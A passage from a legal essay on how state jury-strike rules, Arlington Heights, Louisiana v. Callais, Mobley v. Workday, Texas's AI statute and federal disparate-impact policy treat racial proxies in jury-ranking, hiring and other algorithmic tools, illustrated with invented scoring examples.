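In the running example, suppose the prosecutor tells the judge only that the program gave the four Black jurors a high score for leaning towards acquittal. No state's list is known to include "a high score". The score also makes it hard to compare the struck jurors with those he kept, because none of the jurors he kept scored as high as the eight he struck.

The judge's best response is to ask what went into the score. In *People v. Uriostegui*, a California precedent, a prosecutor struck a juror for "lack of life experience". That phrase is not on the state's list of presumptively invalid reasons, but the appeal court agreed with the defendant that the specific reasons behind it were presumptively invalid. A judge could treat a score the same way.

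In the invented scoring model used earlier, the four Black jurors scored 23 to 26 points above the starting score because of a convicted relative, their address and their answers about the police. If those answers expressed distrust, all of the extra points came from reasons on California's list. In Washington, the reasons for 11 to 14 of those points would be presumptively invalid, but the address, which added the other 12, would be presumptively invalid only if neighbourhood A is a high-crime area.

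If the vendor refuses to open the model, the judge sees only its score. Both states' rules require a lawyer to give reasons for a strike, and a judge could hold that an unexplained score is not a reason. The reasoning in *SanMiguel* supports this, because the justices wrote that a court cannot properly evaluate a strike unless the lawyer explains what he "is inferring from the behavior". They were discussing a juror's demeanour, so a judge would have to extend the point to software.

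Even if the judge accepts the score as a reason for the strike, the defence can run the program on past panels. A consistent racial gap in the results would show that the score is disproportionately associated with race, and the defence would not have to prove why the gap exists or what the prosecutor knew. The results would be evidence about the prosecutor's stated reason, not his record, because strikes by the vendor's other customers are not his own.

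A Washington judge would probably refuse the four peremptory strikes. The result is less certain in California, because a score alone does not trigger the clear-and-convincing burden, and the split on this one jury panel could be due to chance.

The weakness of this approach is that it flags models whether or not they use race. If having a convicted relative predicts votes equally well for jurors of every race, it is not a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, but it is still on Washington's list of presumptively invalid reasons. Testing whether a feature predicts votes only through race would therefore matter much less in Washington than under *Batson*.

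### Evidence of what the rules changed

The clearest change is in appeals. As of 2013, Washington's appellate courts had never reversed a conviction because a trial court wrongly denied a *Batson* challenge. They have since reversed convictions in *Lahman*, *Tesfasilasye*, *Bell* and *State v. Harrison* (2023), a Court of Appeals case in which a Black man was tried for assaulting a police officer.

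A similar shift has occurred in California. In the 20 years to 2013, the state's supreme court found error in only one of the 102 *Batson* claims it decided, according to a list Justice Liu compiled. In 2025, the California Court of Appeal reversed a murder conviction under section 231.7 in *People v. Bieser*. At the Lectern's *Conference recap Part II* (2026) describes *People v. Espiritu*, a 2–1 reversal that the state's supreme court declined to review. Some challenges still fail, as in *People v. Cruz*, where the Court of Appeal found no substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would view ethnicity as a factor.

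These cases cannot be used to calculate a reversal rate because they do not include every appeal. Part of the increase also comes from the remedy, because a California appeal court must order a new trial if the trial judge wrongly rejected an objection, however strong the evidence of guilt. *SanMiguel* left open whether that provision is constitutional.

Appeals are also poor evidence of what happens in ordinary trials, because a defence lawyer who wins an objection gets the juror seated and has nothing to appeal on that point, and a prosecutor who expects an objection may not attempt the strike. The best evidence would be jurors' race and strike rates in the same courts before and after the rule, drawn from records like those reporters assembled in Mississippi. No such comparison appears to exist for Washington. Any comparison would have to account for other changes, such as the pandemic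 restrictions that cut each side's strikes in *Bell* from six to four.

For Arizona, the law professor Nancy Marder wrote in 2024 that it was too soon to tell whether abolition was reducing discrimination.

### Objections to the rules

Judges still decide by impression because no numerical threshold defines what an observer could see. The trial judge and the supreme court reached opposite answers on the same record in *Bell*, and appeal panels split 2–1 in *Espiritu* and *SanMiguel*. In a separate opinion in *Bell*, Justice Yu objected that judges must guess jurors' race from their names and appearance. Gordon McCloud replied that *Batson* already required judges to identify jurors' perceived race, but was so ineffective that the problem rarely arose. This reply answers the objection about guessing better than it answers the concern about inconsistent rulings. Presumptions and fresh review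 on appeal limit the role of impressions, and measuring strike rates could limit it further, but a judge must still decide how large a gap in those rates is too large.

Defence lawyers may lose strikes too, because the rules bind both sides. *Hogan* confirms that Washington's rule protects white jurors. Defence lawyers in Evans's district struck mostly white jurors, and a prosecutor in Washington could cite such a pattern when objecting. Read literally, the presumption against striking jurors for prior contact with police would also cover a defence strike against a juror who is friendly with local officers. In practice, the rules probably burden prosecutors more, because most of the listed reasons are ones prosecutors give. Defence lawyers also gain more from the rules whenever prosecutors have been striking jurors of colour.

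A rule that makes judges consider jurors' race might face an equal protection challenge. Suppose a prosecutor strikes a Black juror and a white juror for the same reason, and the judge refuses only the first strike because the reason is associated with Black jurors. The white juror could argue that she lost her seat because of her race. Washington's justices describe their rule as race-neutral because it protects everyone, and the juror's race in *Hogan* did not stop them from applying the presumption. But they upheld that strike partly because of the race of the jurors whom the state had kept. Their defense of the rule is strongest when a judge refuses strikes of both jurors for a listed reason, and weaker when the outcome depends on the racial count, as it partly did in *Bell*.

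Abolishing peremptory strikes avoids these disputes because it leaves no strikes to judge. Justice Thurgood Marshall recommended abolition in *Batson*. The United Kingdom abolished peremptory strikes in 1988, and Canada did so in 2019 (Saeed, 2026, *What to Know*).

The strongest case against abolishing peremptory strikes concerns defendants. Harawa argues in *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives* that abolition would leave them facing jurors whom they reasonably believe to be biased but cannot remove, and would take away one of the few choices they have in a criminal trial. Abolition may also do little to diversify juries, because people of colour are already underrepresented among those summoned. Prosecutors could still try to remove the same jurors for cause, and jury-ranking software would still help lawyers do this by showing them which jurors to press for an admission of bias.

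English history gives some support to that worry. Gordon McCloud recounts that in 1305 Parliament barred the Crown from making peremptory strikes but let defendants keep them. Judges later assumed that the Crown had good cause whenever it wanted a juror removed, which in practice restored its peremptory strikes.

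## Intent tests in voting, employment and AI statutes

Courts in Washington and California no longer ask what a lawyer intended when striking a juror, but much of American law is moving in the opposite direction. In 2025 and 2026 the Supreme Court tied the main federal voting-rights claim more closely to intent, federal agencies dropped rules against unintended discrimination, and an AI statute that requires intent took effect in Texas. An auditor who finds a race proxy in a hiring tool or an electoral map faces the same difficulty of proving intent as in a *Batson* dispute. Courts accept different evidence in these cases, partly because legislators, employers and software vendors do not have to give a judge their reasons within minutes of deciding.

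### The *Arlington Heights* factors

*Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) concerned a Chicago suburb's refusal to rezone land where a non-profit developer planned 190 townhouses for people with low and moderate incomes. Of the suburb's roughly 64,000 residents, 27 were Black. The Supreme Court held that the refusal was unconstitutional only if discrimination was one of the motives behind it. Officials rarely admit such a motive, so the justices listed kinds of evidence from which a court could infer one.

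| Evidence | What the justices found in the village | A counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal effect | Minorities were 18% of the area's population and 40% of the people eligible for the housing | The racial gap in a replay of past decisions |
| Historical background | The village had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959 | Earlier versions of the model, and the past decisions it learned from |
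| Events leading up to the decision | Nothing suspicious | A vendor deletes race, sees accuracy fall and adds postcodes |
| Departures from normal procedure | None, and the planners held two extra hearings | A feature that skipped the vendor's usual review |
| Departures from the usual criteria | The village had applied its policy on apartments consistently | A feature that stayed in after failing a test that removed others |
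| Statements and records | Officials talked almost entirely about zoning | Emails, design documents and notes on code changes |

The developer lost. The justices wrote that the case would have been far different if the village had suddenly changed the zoning when it learned of plans for integrated housing. They treated unequal effect as a starting point that rarely proves intent by itself, unless it is so stark that only race could explain it.

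Most *Arlington Heights* evidence is in documents, while a *Batson* challenger relies mainly on what the lawyer said in court and which jurors the lawyer kept. *Arlington Heights* therefore suits an audit of a vendor better, if a judge orders the vendor to hand over its records. Even if the challenger proves that race was one motive, the defendant can still win under *Arlington Heights* by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. The Supreme Court has not decided whether this defence applies to jury strikes.

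### Separating race from politics in *Callais*

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids voting rules that result in a racial group having less opportunity than others to elect the candidates it prefers. Congress added the word "results" in 1982, after four justices had read the earlier version to require a discriminatory purpose. For four decades, minority voters could challenge an electoral map by showing that a compact district could be drawn in which they would be the majority, that they largely agreed on candidates, and that white voters usually outvoted them. The judge then weighed all the circumstances.

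On 29 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court made each step much harder in *Louisiana v. Callais*. A federal judge had found that Louisiana's map, with one majority-Black district out of six, probably violated Section 2. The state drew a second such district, and other voters sued because the new lines relied on race. The justices voted 6–3 to strike down the new map and held that Section 2 had not required it.

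Justice Alito wrote for the majority that Section 2 applies only when the evidence supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Challengers who offer a sample map must now draw it without using race as a criterion. The map must also perform as well as the state's own map on all of the state's lawful goals, including political goals such as a set number of Republican seats. Evidence that Black and white voters prefer different candidates must control for party, so that a preference for Democrats does not count as a racial difference. Evidence of discrimination from decades ago carries much less weight than evidence of current discrimination.

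Alito justified these demands partly on the ground that experts can use computers to generate thousands or even millions of maps, so he thought challengers could easily find a fairer map that met the state's goals if one existed. He also gave an example relevant to auditors. If an algorithm applying the state's own criteria produces many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state rejects all of them without a legitimate reason, a court can infer a racial motive without working out what individual legislators were thinking. *Batson* has no equivalent, because nobody can generate a thousand alternative juries that the same lawyer would have found equally acceptable.

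Justice Kagan's dissent, which Barnett and Blackman (2026) reprint in *Louisiana v. Callais*, opens with a hypothetical state. A circular district in the middle is 90% Black, and the five districts around it are 90% white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and attaches each one to a mostly white district, so Black voters can no longer elect their preferred candidates. Under the majority's rule, the legislature only has to explain that it wanted six safe Republican seats. The challengers' map must then also have six safe Republican seats, which is impossible if it includes a majority-Black district.

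Kagan adds that a state could just as easily cite an incumbent it wanted to protect or an old boundary it wanted to keep. She also finds it incoherent to ask challengers to show that a majority-minority district is possible while forbidding them to consider race in drawing it. Her main complaint is that the majority turned the effects test Congress chose into a purpose test.

The majority denied that it was requiring proof of intent. It also had a reason to control for party, since federal courts cannot hear partisan gerrymandering claims and a losing party could otherwise present the same complaint as a racial one. That risk is real, but when race and party nearly coincide, controlling for party makes the challenger lose whether the motive was partisan or racial.

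### What the same demand would mean for an audit

*Callais* governs voting maps and does not bind a judge hearing a *Batson* objection. But lawyers who defend models will probably borrow its reasoning, since the demand to "separate race from the neutral goal" is easy to make about any feature that correlates with race.

An auditor could respond by training many alternative models, the equivalent of computer-drawn maps. In the running example, the prosecutor's model directed 200 of its 400 strikes on 50 past panels at Black jurors, twice as many as a ranking unrelated to race. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 new models on the vendor's data, without race, and 600 of them predict votes as accurately as the vendor's. If those 600 direct between 95 and 130 strikes at Black jurors, accuracy cannot explain the vendor's 200. If most of them come close to 200, the auditor has not separated race from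 the lawful goal. Reporting all 600 is safer than searching for the model with the smallest racial gap, because an opponent could call that search a use of race and, as Kagan points out, the majority did not define "use".

Comparing jurors who lean the same way is the counterpart of controlling for party. In the invented population, 60% of Black jurors and 40% of white jurors lean towards acquittal, wherever they live. One lawyer uses a model based on addresses and strikes 40% of jurors from neighbourhood A and 10% from neighbourhood B. Another uses jurors' direct answers about the case and strikes 30% of those who lean towards acquittal and 5% of the others.

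| Model | Black jurors struck | White jurors struck | Gap | Gap among jurors who lean the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 37% | 13% | 24 points | 24 points |
| Direct answers | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 0 points |

Controlling for jurors' leanings removes the gap that comes from the lawful goal and leaves the gap that comes from the address. To do this, the auditor needs to know each juror's actual leaning, which in practice means using mock jurors who have given a verdict.

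The requirement for an equally good alternative is more troublesome. If the address is the only information available and equal numbers of jurors come from each neighbourhood, a model that predicts A's residents will acquit and B's will convict is right 58% of the time. Without the address, its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. The auditor cannot build a race-blind alternative that predicts as well, because the extra 8 points come entirely from race. Under a strict version of the *Callais* rule, the challenge would fail even though the address is purely a proxy for race.

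That result would be wrong in jury selection, where a prosecutor may not use race to predict votes even if the prediction is accurate. Similarly, in the redistricting case *Cooper v. Harris* (2017), the Supreme Court treated sorting voters by race as suspect even when mapmakers used race to predict how people vote. If a judge did import the *Callais* rule, the alternative model should only have to match the accuracy that the vendor's model achieves without information about race.

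### *Mobley v. Workday*

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets job applicants sue over disparate impact as well as disparate treatment, so those who cannot prove intent can still bring a claim. The Supreme Court recognised impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991.

Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, which sells hiring software, shows how much it can matter whether a plaintiff claims discriminatory intent or disparate impact. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but kept the disparate impact claims, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination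 Liability* (2024). Mobley had alleged that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but Lin held that such knowledge was not enough to show intent.

Lin also ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools, which resolves part of the "neutral vendor" problem for impact claims. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that before the hearing she asked the lawyers about a vendor that knowingly supplies a service that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. Such a vendor could say that it knew about the result without intending it, but a filter that specific would be hard to explain on any ground except race.

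To establish an impact claim, the applicants must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that the practice caused it. They do not have to show why the vendor built the tool as it did. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (May 2025), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. She reasoned that a shared scoring system either has an unequal effect on older applicants or does not, so one body of evidence can settle the question for everyone. A *Batson* challenger, by contrast, normally has evidence from only one panel of a few dozen people.

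Mobley alleges that one of Workday's tools detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them, which would make it similar to a juror model trained on a prosecutor's past strikes. Workday told the court that the tool only connects employers to other companies' software.

The impact claims have survived every major challenge so far. In March 2026 Lin held that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive (2026) reported. Workday said its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" protected characteristics. That would be a strong answer to a disparate treatment claim, but it barely addresses disparate impact.

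By June 2026, Mobley was pursuing impact claims over race, disability and age. Lin also allowed claims under California law and let a plaintiff who had survived cancer argue that the tools treat gaps for medical leave as a proxy for illness (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She dismissed a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). No court has yet decided whether the tools have an unequal effect.

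### Texas's AI statute

Texas adopted an intent test in its general law on AI, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). An early draft, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, was broader and included unlawful "differential treatment or impact" in "algorithmic discrimination". The draft also required impact assessments for high-risk systems, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*.

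The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes it illegal to build or use an AI system with the intent of discriminating against a protected group in ways that other laws already forbid. A disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to show that intent, so the state can combine an audit with other evidence, such as an email about why someone added a feature. Insurers already covered by other discrimination rules are exempt, and a federally insured bank complies if it follows banking law.

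Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. A company has 60 days after receiving a notice to fix the problem, and the attorney general cannot sue if it does so and documents the fix. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. The definitions are broad enough to cover a juror-ranking program sold in Texas, but a struck juror could not sue under the act.

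The attorney general can demand descriptions of a system's purpose, training data, inputs and known limitations, along with other reasonably necessary documents, which is more than most defence lawyers can get from a vendor.

The act also protects a defendant that discovers a violation through its own testing. This provision fits an intent test awkwardly, because a company that set out to discriminate already knows it did, and accidental discrimination doesn't break the rule. The provision could help a company that discovers intentional discrimination by one of its employees. It also reassures companies that worry an audit would create evidence against them.

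### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". That December, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate impact rule under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money (Banks, Charles and colleagues, *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, 2026). Only federal agencies had been able to enforce that rule since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so private plaintiffs cannot take the government's place.

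In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued two more opinions. In one, it concluded that the federal guidance on impact in employment is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions based on race. The office reads the law as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. In the other, it concluded that the main federal fair lending law contains no impact rule.

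These opinions do not bind judges and cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still sue under the provisions Congress enacted in 1991, and Mobley's suit has continued. But the government has changed its position. In 2024 the federal employment regulator filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable, and the legal office now treats that regulator's impact guidance as unlawful.

### When a neutral criterion favours a group

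The federal government has meanwhile used the idea of a proxy for a different purpose. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at American universities. The ruling left open how universities and employers could use race-neutral criteria that tend to favour Black or Latino applicants.

Under a Justice Department memorandum of 29 July 2025, a neutral criterion is an unlawful proxy if an organisation selects it because it correlates with a protected characteristic, or uses it with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. The examples include requirements for "lived experience", recruiting in places chosen mainly for their racial make-up, and scholarships for first-generation students if the aim is to raise one group's share. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *DOJ Issued New Guidance on Unlawful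 Discrimination* (2025) describes many of these practices as previously understood to be legal. The White House budget director instructed federal agencies to follow the memorandum (Vought, 2025, *Eliminating Funding of Unlawful Discrimination*), and organisations that ignore it risk losing federal grants.

This intentional definition of a proxy can cover attempts to include a racial group as well as attempts to exclude one. A vendor that adds postcodes to a juror model to remove Black jurors is using a proxy for race, and so is a university that recruits by postcode to admit more Black students. A university that prefers poor applicants because they are poor is not using a proxy for race, even if many of them are Black.

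Statistical definitions would often give a different answer. First-generation status predicts financial need among students of the same race, so on the strict "only" reading it is not a proxy for race, whatever the university intended. Hellman's account also clears the university, because it depends on whether using a feature demeans people as using race would.

Whether the same definition should govern both cases depends on the law's purpose. A ban on sorting people by race would cover both the vendor and the university, while a ban on keeping a group in a subordinate position would cover only the vendor. A university could also argue under *Feeney* that it acted because of the benefit to some applicants and merely in spite of the burden on others. That argument is weak where places are limited, since raising one group's share lowers another's. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter,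 and in 2024 it declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's neutral admissions policy, over a dissent by Justice Alito.

The government can use one definition of intent in both settings only if it accepts the same standard of proof in both. In *Callais*, the challengers lost because politics could explain the map as well as race could. By that standard, the Justice Department would have to show that a university's interest in first-generation students could not explain its preference for them. But the memorandum also warns that an "intent to influence demographic representation" risks breaking the law, and it advises organisations to document neutral reasons for any criterion that might correlate with race. The government would be applying different standards if it readily inferred intent when a criterion helped Black applicants but demanded an alternative map when one hurt Black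 voters.

The advice on documentation could help auditors, because a vendor that follows it will have a dated explanation for each feature that correlates with race. Under an intent test, that explanation may be more useful to them than access to the model.

### Whether to move from intent to impact

Ralph Richard Banks and Victor Wu, of Stanford, argue in their article *From Intent to Impact* that constitutional law should rely less on intent in the age of AI. Their shorter essay with Charles and Overton supports this with the example of a lender whose model has no data on race but learns that people who shop at certain stores, use certain banks or live in certain areas are more likely to default. Some of these features predict default partly because segregation and unequal wealth have tied them to race. Nobody meant to discriminate and the model does not classify anyone by race, so neither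 of the Supreme Court's two main categories applies, and only an impact rule would reach the lender.

Banks and colleagues go too far when they also call the intent standard unworkable, "if not incoherent", for AI, on the grounds that nobody can explain an opaque system well enough to infer what a person intended. The developer who adds postcodes to recover a lost racial signal has a human intention that emails can reveal. The argument is much stronger for the lender, because better access to the model would only confirm that nobody intended the result.

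The main legal objection is that reducing a racial gap on purpose may itself be intentional discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates outscored Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled for the white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who sued. Justice Scalia wrote that disparate-impact rules put "a racial thumb on the scales" and predicted a conflict between them and equal protection. Banks and colleagues expect the current Court to extend that reasoning. Five weeks after *Callais*, a majority of the Court referred to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time.

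On that view, an employer that finds a racial gap in its screening model and retrains the model to shrink it could face a suit from white applicants. Banks and colleagues cite Ho and Xiang, who think that courts would treat most such corrections as affirmative action, and Kim, who argues that correcting a model does not classify anyone by race. *Ricci* may also be narrower than it looks, because the city discarded its exam results after candidates had spent months preparing. An employer that compares models before using any of them does not upset applicants' expectations in that way.

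Another objection is that impact can be measured in more than one way. Suppose 60 of 100 Black jurors and 40 of 100 white jurors lean towards acquittal, and a model flags exactly those jurors. To flag 50 of each group, it would have to miss 10 Black jurors who lean that way and wrongly flag 10 white jurors who do not. Equalizing selection rates would therefore make error rates unequal. Banks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that current doctrine gives little guidance on choosing between such disparities.

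Disparate-impact law would also allow some accurate models. A vendor's model would fail the test for a less discriminatory alternative if it struck twice as many Black jurors as an equally accurate rival. A perfectly accurate model would pass, because no equally accurate rival has a smaller gap.

Jury selection fits this framework poorly for another reason. An employer can point to job performance, which is a legitimate goal under the law, but a prosecutor uses a juror model to seat people who will convict. It is hard to see how much racial disparity a judge should accept in exchange for that. Under the state rules on jury strikes, judges avoid this question by considering whether a strike appears racial, without weighing how well it served the lawyer's side.
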